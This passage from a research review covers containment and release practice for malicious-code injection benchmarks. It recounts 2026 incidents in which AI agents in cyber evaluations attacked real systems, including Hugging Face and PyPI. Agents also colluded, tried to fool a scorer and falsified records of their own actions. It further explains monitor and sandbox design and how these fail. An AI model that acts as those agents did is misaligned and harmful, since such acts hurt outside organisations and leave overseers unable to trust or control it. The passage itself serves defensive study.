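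The prompt also didn't tell agents to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models whose training was supposed to cover this. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concludes from the published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them. That fairly describes the wording, but a human tester would hardly need a written rule against attacking other people's systems.

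It is less clear what the agent believed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded in its written reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the site that hosted the project. Yet it apparently assumed that two unconnected developers were part of the exercise. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and that its findings so far are mixed. It also can't say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

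### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, and OpenAI's misuse classifiers were off. Over the following days, hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

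The two detailed accounts of the incident are OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is an inquiry for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Both accounts trace the trouble to tasks that the agents could not solve. According to OpenAI, no model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed after they found a way to communicate. An unsolved task was therefore about

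(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Difficulty probably explains part of this, since agents work longer on hard tasks and so have more time to explore.

About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service that was only meant to supply software packages. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

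The agents' search for information about the scorer led them to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon most of the agents on the message board were taking part in an attack, about 700 in all. They ran code on 41 of the company's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

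The instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, and the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope, so a loophole in the instructions doesn't explain this case. The agents joined in because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is better, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

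OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to communicate and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team decided the run could continue. A week later, heavy agent traffic brought the service down, and investigators found that somebody or something had gained administrator access. OpenAI replaced the service, fixed the flaw it knew about and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to exchange messages.

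OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

The main events are well established, but the evidence about the agents' reasoning is weaker. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false entries, because agents had learned to make the record show a different action from the one they had taken. The investigators found only small,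 obvious tests of this method, but could not rule out subtler false entries.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that the company had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That is encouraging for ordinary customers, but researchers often replace the standard instructions with their own.

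### Tests that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in 6 of 141,006 test runs. Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests, had supplied the test environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the environments connected to the internet, so the agents didn't have to break out of them. The agents had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

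In one of these runs, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while trying to reach a fictional company. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that system to get into that company's database.

The other two incidents involved different models. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular normally checks for such matches but missed this one. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

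Anthropic at first described these as mainly operational failures, in which the models acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief that their environment was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. In a longer assessment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the PyPI run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

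The researchers also showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on and had been reckless about the possible harm.

The research model may also have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran that part of the test, the model continued its attack in most attempts.

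Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. It then screened about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack, and has agreed to let METR investigate all four cases.

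Meta disclosed a similar incident on 6 August. Fortune (2026) reports that Irregular had again accidentally given a model internet access. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The article also reports that sources told the news site The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the other company's internal systems.

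The internet connection was a mistake in these tests, but Irregular argues that some tests need one. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

### What carries over to injection pipelines?

Incident rates vary too much between tests to predict the rate in a new one. AISI's tests had incidents in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), while Anthropic's July review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs (0.004%). If each of MalSkillBench's 3,757 candidates had required one agent run, we would expect about 308 incidents at AISI's rate and about 0.16 at Anthropic's. At Anthropic's rate, a team with poor containment would most likely finish the benchmark without noticing a problem.

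The two organisations also counted different things. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, while Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems, which few if any of AISI's agents appear to have gained. Neither figure is much evidence about agents doing other kinds of work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) argues that hacking tests are especially likely to produce this behaviour because they favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and because companies run them thousands of times. Each Claude run that ended in an incident involved between 10 and 34 hours of work. In MalSkillBench, by contrast, the agent in the container had at most six minutes to carry out an ordinary request, so it had little reason or time to look for a way out.

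An agent that writes the attacks could face more of this pressure. In MalSkillBench, 543 candidates never passed verification, and some combinations of attack and host program may be nearly impossible to make work. Guo and colleagues limited the number of retries and used a language model to write the samples. A code agent with broad access and instructions to continue until a sample passes would be in a situation closer to that of OpenAI's agents.

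Such an agent would probably find it easier to fake a pass than to attack anyone. Many of OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scorer, and some learned to falsify the record of their own actions. If an agent can alter the evidence used for runtime verification, a benchmark could include samples that are labelled as working attacks but do nothing. These samples would harm nobody outside the laboratory, but they would make the detection results wrong and could be hard to spot.

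Injection pipelines can also share the network conditions that made the July incidents possible. Some of the MCP servers in MCPTrojanBench exchange data with outside services, so completely isolating them during a test would change how they behave. Researchers may also invent addresses or company names for a payload, and an invented name may turn out to belong to someone, as Irregular discovered. The sample could then contact a stranger's system even if the agent running it behaved correctly.

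Most of the organisations in these incidents had deliberately turned off the developers' classifiers, so those classifiers protected them no more than they would a team using an open model. Several of the organisations responded by adding stricter network controls and live monitoring.

None of the incident reports describes injected samples leaking from a benchmark. This is only weak evidence that no leak has happened, because the reports cover hacking tests, not research collections of malware. But agents exposed other benchmark material. OpenAI found that its agents had taken a private archive belonging to CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, and placed an encrypted copy in a public dataset. The agents also replaced a trusted CyberGym component in OpenAI's internal package service with their own version, although OpenAI found no sign that any other test had run it.

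The package that Mythos 5 put on PyPI is the closest parallel to an escaped sample. PyPI's security systems removed it, but only after it had run on real machines. An injected sample with a live payload could spread as quickly if a researcher or an agent uploaded it to a public registry by mistake.

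## How can researchers contain the samples and the agents?

The safest arrangement is to run injected samples and code agents on disposable, isolated machines that hold nothing valuable and have no route to the internet. Any of these controls can fail, so researchers need more than one for each hazard. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that nobody should treat a single control as fully reliable, and that controls should overlap without depending on each other. Two controls that each fail in 1 run in 100 will both fail in about 1 run in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but they may both fail in 1 run in 100 if they rely on the same misconfigured machine.

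| Hazard | Main measures | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A sample contacts a real system | Closed network, reserved addresses, stand-in servers | Every exception is a possible way out |
| A sample damages the host computer | Disposable virtual machine, no shared folders, limits on time and memory | Containers share the core of the host's operating system |
| An agent acts beyond its task | Written limits, achievable tasks, live monitoring with a stop control | Rare misbehaviour is hard to spot among planned attacks |
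| A sample reaches a public repository or registry | No publishing rights, blocked uploads, encrypted storage | An agent with internet access can open its own account |
| Somebody later mistakes a sample for clean code | Labels, file fingerprints, deletion | A label inside the sample can give a detector the answer |

### Keeping samples away from real systems

A network that is closed by default blocks all traffic except to destinations the researchers have listed, and that list can be very short. In August 2026, Anthropic set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Under these rules, the only outside connection in a cybersecurity test should by default be to the model itself, and the testers should verify this before every evaluation.

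The rules also require the model's API key to stay outside the test environment. This is especially important with injected samples, because many of them steal keys and passwords and could take a real one. If the agent runs inside the environment, as it did in MalSkillBench, a program outside can add the key to each request before it reaches the model.

Researchers can still verify most attacks with the network closed. The monitoring software that Guo and colleagues used for MalSkillBench recorded system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A program must make a system call before it can send traffic off the machine, so the record shows an attempted connection even if a firewall blocks it.

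Some payloads need a reply before they do anything else, so researchers can set up a stand-in server inside the closed network to provide it. Zhu and colleagues did this for CIPR, replacing the attacker's server with a mock one. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrojanBench, a benchmark of 384 altered repositories, and came with a tool that captures outgoing email locally.

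The exceptions need as much care as the rule. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages and could reach other systems. Researchers can often avoid this exception by downloading everything a sample needs beforehand. The security company Straiker says it does this for its test system, which fixes and checks the version of each package before a run starts. An exception for a code-hosting site is riskier than it looks, because a rule that allows downloads from a site will often allow uploads too.

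MCP servers are harder to isolate because many are only useful when connected to an outside service. Researchers could record the service's replies and play them back in later runs. This works for predictable requests, such as asking for the time in Kolkata, but not for a tool whose requests change each time. For those tools, researchers could allow connections to that service alone and use a test account with no private data or payment details, since injected code runs inside the server and may be able to read whatever login it uses.

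Invented addresses can also cause trouble if someone registers them. Internet standards reserve certain domain endings, such as .test and .invalid, so nobody can register addresses that use them. A made-up company name has no such protection. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular recommends checking invented names again before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

If every malicious sample in a benchmark contacts a reserved .test domain and no harmless one does, a detector can score perfectly by looking for ".test". Yuan and colleagues avoided a similar problem when they filled in the address placeholders in MCPTrojanBench by including addresses that harmless tools also contacted, so the destination alone couldn't reveal an attack.

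Placeholders also make storage safer. If researchers fill them in only on the test machine, a stored copy of an attack that needs a particular target won't have one. This doesn't help with attacks that find their own targets, such as those that look for other machines on the network. Filled-in addresses are not completely safe either, because private networks reuse the same address ranges, and the address of a test machine in the laboratory could also belong to a file server in somebody's office.

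### Protecting the host computer

Most of the published benchmarks ran their samples in containers, which are quick to create and delete. But according to Docker's *Isolation layers*, containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel may therefore let a program in a container reach the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker would have to break through another boundary to reach the host.

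This difference matters for some of the attacks in MalSkillBench. Guo and colleagues' category of privilege escalation, in which an attack gains more control over a computer than it should have, includes escaping from a container, so a container alone is a poor choice for testing samples that do this. The benchmark also covers programs that encrypt files for ransom and programs that multiply until the computer stalls. Limits on memory and running time reduce the damage from programs that multiply, and the six-minute cap on each MalSkillBench run would have helped.

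*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published by AISI in August 2025, describes three add-ons for Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing AI models. One runs simple groups of containers, one manages larger and more complex environments, and one uses virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI also built SandboxEscapeBench, announced in March 2026, to measure whether agents can break out of containers.

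Each run should also start on a new machine, which protects both the host and the accuracy of the labels. A sample might leave behind a program that starts later, and if the next sample ran on the same machine, the monitoring software could attribute that program's actions to the new sample. Straiker says its product gives every attempt a fresh virtual machine, storage volume, set of credentials and network identity, and carries nothing over from the previous attempt.

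Researchers can't remove what an agent has left outside its machine. OpenAI (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public. Deleting that other agent's machine would not have deleted the token.

Shared folders are an easily overlooked gap. According to guidance from the University of Cambridge, a code agent in one of Docker's sandboxes can work on the project folder from which the user started it, but can't see the host's other files or its secrets. Access to the project folder is intended for ordinary programming, but an agent injecting attacks may put malicious code into that folder on the researcher's own computer, where an editor or a build tool could later run it outside the sandbox. It is safer to copy the project into the virtual machine and take out only the records needed for analysis.

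NVIDIA recommends blocking a code agent from writing outside its working folder and from changing configuration files wherever they are. Programs outside the sandbox often read and act on those files. An injection pipeline may have to let the agent change configuration files if the attack under study involves one, which is another reason to keep the whole project off the host.

Rules about file locations don't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *RepoGuardBench* (Li, 2026) tested how well small local code agents resist malicious instructions hidden in repositories. Even with a strict sandbox, unsafe actions went through 2.1% of the time. In most of these cases, a file of rules for the agent prompted it to delete a project's tests. An agent fixing a bug usually needs to edit project files, so a rule based on location may also let it delete the tests. This is a minor problem when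 researchers work on a throwaway copy, but it could spoil an injected sample if they needed those tests to check that the program still worked.

### Keeping agents within their task

AISI's guidance classifies isolation by the tools a model can use, its ability to affect the host, and its access to the network. Limiting tools is often the easiest of the three for an injection pipeline. An agent that adds code to a project needs to read, edit and run files, but not to browse the web, send email or publish code.

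Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. Because the researchers control Inspect, they can record or refuse each command before it runs. AISI acknowledges that an agent in the sandbox might one day attack Inspect through the information it sends back, and says it is considering defences.

#### What testers changed after the 2026 incidents

AISI allowed open internet access in the test where agents targeted real people. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding to its practice ranges the detailed network controls that its other tests already had. It is also introducing extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope. Its general principle is that containment shouldn't depend on the model's good behavior.

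Semafor reports that Irregular went further and cut off all internet access for the models it tests. The company had earlier argued that some tests need the internet to be realistic. That argument is reasonable for tests that measure how much damage a model could do, but it is much weaker for an injection pipeline, which only has to produce a program and check that the payload runs.

Under Anthropic's rules for outside testers, every prompt should also state which targets and actions are allowed, and should express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". In the tests at Irregular, the models were falsely told they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

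A list of forbidden systems can leave gaps. OpenAI reports that AISI's prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. Instructions for an injection pipeline should probably name the one folder and the few test servers that the agent may use and forbid everything else. Agents can still break written limits, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face despite recognising that it was out of scope.

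Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way. An injection pipeline can't always meet this condition, since some attacks may not fit some projects. Researchers can instead let the agent report that an attack doesn't fit, without counting that as a failure, and limit how long it tries. The limit also matters because OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work, the more likely they were to explore their environment and join the unauthorised message board.

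#### Testing the containment first

Anthropic wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before an evaluation. The model examines the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. These rules apply to organisations testing models with reduced safeguards, not to ordinary customers, and a small academic team may find them hard to follow. Such a team could at least run a simple program that tries to contact an outside address, read a file on the host and upload to a registry, and confirm that all three attempts fail.

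A clean trial provides limited reassurance about rare behaviour. If an agent makes n independent attempts and never escapes, the 95% upper limit on its true escape rate is about

3 / n.

After 300 attempts without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 1%. Irregular found incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and it would take about 30,000 attempts without an incident to show that a rate was that low. Trials are much better at finding a misconfigured network, because it usually fails the same way every time.

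#### Monitoring with a stop control

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Reviewing records afterwards can't prevent harm, and it can miss things, as Anthropic's first search did.

Monitoring is unusually difficult when the work consists of attacks. Irregular points out that existing tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test, while the real incidents tended to occur late, after hundreds of steps. A monitor for an injection pipeline would have the same problem if it looked for malicious code, because every successful sample contains some. It should instead check whether anything has crossed a boundary, such as a connection to an unlisted address, a file written outside the project or an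 attempt to log in somewhere. Anthropic's rules similarly require testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise.

False alarms are less of a problem here than in a software marketplace. Suppose a pipeline makes 10,000 runs, one of which involves a real incident, and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of the others. About 100 of the 101 stops would be mistakes. But if each run lasts no more than six minutes, as in MalSkillBench, repeating those 100 runs would take at most ten hours of machine time. Researchers can therefore use a fairly sensitive monitor.

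Neither the agent nor the sample should be able to alter the monitor, its records or the stop control. In Straiker's system, the machine that runs the test has no credentials for the main store of evidence and doesn't control its own network isolation. This separation also makes it harder for an agent to fake a pass in runtime verification, because the evidence comes from a source the agent can't access.

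OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, on records from the Hugging Face incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI chose those records because it already knew they contained an attack, so the test provides little evidence of how the reviewer would handle unfamiliar behaviour or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

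### Keeping samples out of public registries

A copied repository often keeps a link to the public project it came from. If the test machine also has saved login details, one routine command could submit the malicious version to the original project. Removing the link and the login details prevents this. The account that runs the pipeline shouldn't have permission to publish anywhere.

Taking away an agent's publishing rights protects against accidents but not against a determined agent with internet access, so researchers also need to close the network. Mythos 5 had no PyPI account when it decided to publish its malicious package. According to Anthropic, it tried to get a phone number, failed, found an email provider that didn't require one, and used the new address to register.

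People can also publish a sample by mistake, for instance by saving it in a folder that syncs with a shared drive or by including it in the code that accompanies a paper. Malware researchers commonly keep samples in archives encrypted with a password, so that nobody can run one by clicking on it and most automatic tools can't open the contents. Researchers should store the password separately and unpack the archive only on the isolated machine.

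Candidates that fail verification need the same treatment, because they may still be harmful. MalSkillBench's pipeline discarded 543 of them, and some may have contained working malicious code that the agent in the container never ran. These files have little value for the benchmark, so it makes sense to delete them first.

Researchers have to delete backups, virtual machine snapshots and temporary copies as well as the main files. Some copies are outside their control. If a commercial model wrote or examined the code, for example, its provider may keep the conversation for a time. Researchers may also need to keep the verified samples so that others can check their results. In that case, a fixed review date is more realistic than a promise to delete everything when the project ends.

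### Labelling samples without helping the detector

An injected sample is designed to look like the program it came from, so someone who finds it later may mistake it for the original. A colleague might reuse the code, or an automated system might collect it as an example of harmless software. A clear notice inside each sample would be the simplest protection, but it would ruin the benchmark.

Suppose that a marker m appears in every malicious sample and in no harmless one. A detector could then flag any program with the marker. It would have perfect recall and no false alarms, and it would be useless against real attacks. The information a marker gives away depends on the ratio

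P(m | malicious) / P(m | harmless).

If only malicious samples have the marker, the denominator is zero and any sample with the marker is malicious. The ratio is 1 when the marker is equally likely in malicious and benign samples, in which case it carries no information about the label.

This is why Yuan and colleagues removed the canary, their signal that an attack had run, from the finished samples in MCPTrojanBench. They used the canary to verify samples rather than trace them, but any fixed marker raises the same problem. Removing it makes the benchmark sample slightly different from the one that passed verification, so a mistake during removal could break an attack without anyone noticing. It also means the canary can't help identify a leaked copy.

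Researchers can avoid this conflict by keeping the label outside the tested data. They can put the warning on the encrypted archive and record each sample's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, in a separate list. Anyone with the list could check whether a suspicious file came from the benchmark, and the detector would never see the warning or the list. However, changing a single character in a file changes its hash, so this method only recognises exact copies.

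Labels can leak in less obvious ways. Guo and colleagues' pipeline stores the behaviours expected of each malicious skill in a separate file within the skill's own folder. The pipeline needs that file for verification, but a scanner that reads the whole folder would find the answer unless the file is removed. Folder names can also reveal the answer if a detector receives a full file path that includes the word "malicious". The test software should copy each program into a folder with a neutral name and leave out anything a real user wouldn't receive.

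Researchers could also put a marker in both the malicious samples and the harmless comparison programs. A random code, unique to each file and recorded in a private list, would make copies traceable even after small edits. It would also keep the ratio at 1, provided that the codes in both groups followed the same pattern. A plain-language warning would work less well because it might lead a detector based on a language model to flag harmless programs, and might make a code agent more cautious by indicating that it was in a test. A random code would help only with accidents, since anyone who wanted to misuse a sample could delete it.

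### How realistic can an inert payload be?

An inert payload might only create an empty file or send a message to a test server. It is the only measure described here that still works if all the others fail, because an escaped copy can't hurt anyone. However, results from harmless stand-ins may not apply to real attacks.

Inert attacks can be enough when a test measures whether agents will follow malicious instructions. The main result of such a test is the agent's decision, which researchers can observe without letting any real harm follow. RepoGuardBench used five inert attack goals for this reason. It reported the unsafe actions that agents proposed separately from those they carried out. Among the four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder it tested, the rate of proposed unsafe actions rose from 0% for the smallest (1.5 billion parameters) to 83% for the largest (14 billion), and completed unsafe actions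 rose as well.

Detectors are different because they examine the payload itself. ShieldNet, Yuan and colleagues' detector, looks for patterns in network traffic, so it would find nothing if the payload only created an empty file. Antivirus engines often look for known malicious files, which an inert sample wouldn't contain. In both cases, a miss would reveal very little about how the detector handles real malware.

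Inert samples could instead inflate detection scores. If researchers write all their inert payloads to the same simple pattern, the payloads may be easier to recognise than real ones. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a score on inert samples is either a lower or an upper limit on real performance.

Inert payloads also make samples harder to label. If the added code only creates an empty file, a detector that passes it as harmless is arguably right. An agent that sees that the code does no damage and continues without a warning may have shown good judgement. Researchers have to decide in advance what makes a sample malicious, for example that it performs a hidden action the user didn't request, and the detector has to use the same definition.

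Many researchers compromise by running real attacks on dummy data. In TrojanBench, Yang, Hou and colleagues planted fake secrets in test copies of repositories. They counted a theft as successful only if the fake values appeared in captured email sent while the agent was working. For attacks that delete files, they hashed decoy files beforehand and checked afterwards whether any had changed or disappeared. These checks are more reliable than asking a language model whether the attack worked, and a successful attack exposes or destroys nothing valuable.

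Dummy data makes the experiment safe, but the payload can still steal or delete real files if someone runs the sample on an ordinary computer. The sample therefore needs the same isolation and storage as any other malware. The same is true of MCPTrojanBench's attacks on a test network and MalSkillBench's repackaged malware.

Researchers could find out how much realism they lose by making two versions of some samples, one with a live payload and one with an inert payload, and running the same detector on both. If n is the number of pairs and d is the share of pairs on which the detector gives different answers, the 95% margin of error for the difference in recall is about

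1.96 × √(d / n)

when the two recall rates are close. With 200 pairs and different answers on 10% of them, the margin would be about 4.4 percentage points. If the rates agreed that closely, the researchers could use inert payloads for the rest of a large benchmark and destroy the 200 live samples after the comparison. If they differed widely, the benchmark would need live payloads, at least for that type of detector, and the stronger containment that goes with them.

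## What should be published, and who decides?

Researchers who build an injection benchmark can usually publish their results, cleaned recordings and checking tools, while sharing live samples only with people they have vetted and keeping the generator private. This lets other teams check most of the findings and gives attackers little they can use. The researchers largely make this decision alone, because ethics boards rarely consider what happens after publication, conferences often see a paper when it is already online, and websites and courts tend to act once the material is out.

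### The options for release

| What researchers publish | What others can check | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | Whether the figures agree with each other | Which kinds of attack detectors tend to miss |
| Recorded traces | Detectors that read network traffic or activity logs | Examples of what a monitor sees, but usually no working code |
| Verification tools | Whether the test for a successful attack is sound | Very little |
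| Gated samples | Any detector or agent, if the team gets approval | Nothing, unless a copy leaks or an applicant lies |
| Open samples | Any detector or agent | Working malicious code |
| The generator | The whole experiment, including how the samples came about | A supply of new samples |

The order is only approximate, since a careless recording can give away more than a verification tool does.

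Results are more useful when they are detailed. Guo and colleagues published each detector's recall for separate kinds of behaviour, which is how an outsider can tell that their list of leaders on real attacks left out Sentry's scanner. Results for each sample would allow more. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of the attacks. The share caught by at least one of them is

r₁ + r₂ − r₁₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two recall rates and r₁₂ is the share that both catch. If they catch the same attacks, the combined figure is still 80%, and running both is a waste of time. If each catches everything the other misses, it is 100%. Overall scores can't distinguish these cases. A list of numbered samples with each detector's verdict can, and nobody has to see the code.

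Recorded traces go further, because other researchers can run new detectors on them. They would suit MCPTrojanBench especially well, because they would be enough to retrain ShieldNet or compare it with another detector of the same kind. They could not be used to test a scanner that reads code. They would also need careful cleaning, because ShieldNet's system decrypts the agent's web traffic, and a recording could include access keys, account details or a script that the payload downloaded.

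Agent skills can also be published in redacted form. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, describes a dataset of 67,453 public skill versions. It pairs redacted instructions and cleaned files with the findings of three kinds of scanner, which is enough to study where scanners disagree. However, redaction can distort a test. If the removed passages are mostly in malicious skills, a detector could learn to flag the redactions.

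Another team needs the generator to repeat the whole experiment, for instance to test whether a different language model would write attacks that are harder to detect. But the generator is also one of the products most likely to help attackers. Without it, readers can still use a written description of the pipeline, with the number of attempts and failures for each type of attack, to answer many of the same questions about how representative the samples are.

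### What three benchmark teams decided

Yang, Hou and colleagues chose to release only part of TrojanBench in October 2026. Their public package contains verification tools, software for preparing harmless starting projects, and documentation. They left out the generator, the payload generators, a reusable library of attack methods and the altered repositories. Outsiders can therefore examine how the team decided that an attack had succeeded, but they can't check whether any particular attack did. The researchers acknowledge this and state that their results came from the original system, not the reduced package.

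In their limitations section, the researchers also promise to release the benchmark under controlled access, so that other teams won't have to repeat the costly work of generating it. This is compatible with the ethical statement, which excludes the altered repositories only from the current public release. But they don't explain in either passage who may apply for access, who will decide, or what the conditions will be. Until they settle those questions, the samples are in effect withheld.

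The appendix prints the generator's prompts word for word, although the ethical statement excludes the generator from the release. The prompts are only part of the generator, and the software that uses them and the library of attack methods remain private. AI researchers often print prompts to help readers judge the work, but a sentence on the purpose of each prompt would have been enough for most readers. The researchers seem to have applied their release policy to the files that accompany the paper but not to the paper itself.

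The policy rightly withholds both the generator and the record of successful attacks. Printing the prompts weakens that protection but does not remove it.

Guo and colleagues made the opposite choice for MalSkillBench. In the abstract, they announce the release of the dataset, code, baselines and results. In the closing section, "Open Source", they list the dataset, baselines and evaluation pipeline, and give a public GitHub address with no conditions on access. Read literally, "code" includes the generator, but the closing section could also describe a release without it. None of the paper's eight numbered sections is about ethics.

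Releasing the samples openly is defensible in this case. Most of the attacks are adapted from ones already in circulation, and a shortage of public samples was one of the researchers' main reasons for building the benchmark. The argument for releasing the generator is weaker, because nobody needs it to compare detectors. Its release also deserved an explicit justification, even a short one.

MCPTrojanBench has no stated publication decision to assess. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the December version of the ShieldNet paper, includes neither an ethics statement nor a release plan. The April version has no ethics statement after its conclusion, where one would usually appear. A dash in the December version's table comparing MCPTrojanBench with other benchmarks can mean that a dataset has not been released,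 but the paper gives no information about whether or when readers will be able to get MCPTrojanBench.

The ShieldNet paper gives detailed training settings, down to the learning rate and the model of graphics card. Another team could use these settings but would lack the labelled examples needed for training. Readers can't tell whether the researchers withheld the samples to prevent misuse or haven't released them yet. The samples are unavailable for now in either case, but they are likely to stay that way only if the researchers withheld them deliberately.

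### Why other researchers want the samples

One reason to publish is to let others check the results. In the April version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.172 on the whole test for a scanner called Ramparts. They also reported that it scored 0.000 both on server categories represented in ShieldNet's training data and on those that weren't. An F1 score of zero means that the scanner caught no attacks. If the two groups together make up the whole test, as they appear to, the overall score should also have been zero.

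The December version gives Ramparts a much lower overall score. A careful reader could have found the contradiction in April from the published tables, but would have needed the samples to tell which figure was wrong. The error, if it was one, made little difference to the conclusion. An error in ShieldNet's own score would matter much more and might not produce a contradiction that readers could find in the tables.

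Access to the skills also lets others correct the labels. Yang, Ying and colleagues could dispute some of MalSkillBench's labels, and Wang, Liu and colleagues could find conflicts between sources, only because they had the skills themselves and not just a table of results.

Another reason is that nobody can compare detectors fairly if each company tests its own product on its own data. Guo and colleagues complain that Snyk and Antiy published counts and summaries of malicious skills but withheld the skills themselves. The largest public academic collection they could find had 157 samples, 86 of them from a single upload. Developers were evaluating detectors on private datasets with different measures of success.

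The choice of data can decide which product looks best. A company whose product behaved like VirusTotal could truthfully advertise either its high score on the real skills or its low score on the full benchmark, and would presumably choose the high one. Buyers would have no way to find out about the low score. This is the best argument for giving outsiders access to samples, because a misleading comparison harms the people who rely on the detector.

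When weighing the benefits of an open release against its risks, a benchmark's makers shouldn't assume that many researchers will use it. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* that conference rules have made research materials more available and improved their quality, but have not yet led to more reuse or to teams building on each other's work. MalSkillBench may be an exception, since at least two other groups used its data in the year it appeared.

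Open samples also wear out as a test. Security companies can add them to their databases, and language models may encounter them in training. Let s be the share of the benchmark that a detector has already seen. Then

measured recall = s × r(seen) + (1 − s) × r(new),

where r(seen) and r(new) are its recall on familiar and unfamiliar samples. If a product has seen 60% of the samples and catches all of those, but catches only 20% of new ones, it will score 68%. The published figure would be more than three times its recall on attacks it hasn't seen. Adding samples to a database does protect people from those exact files, so the release isn't wasted. But researchers who want a lasting test need to hold some samples back, whatever they think about misuse.

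### Is controlled access enough?

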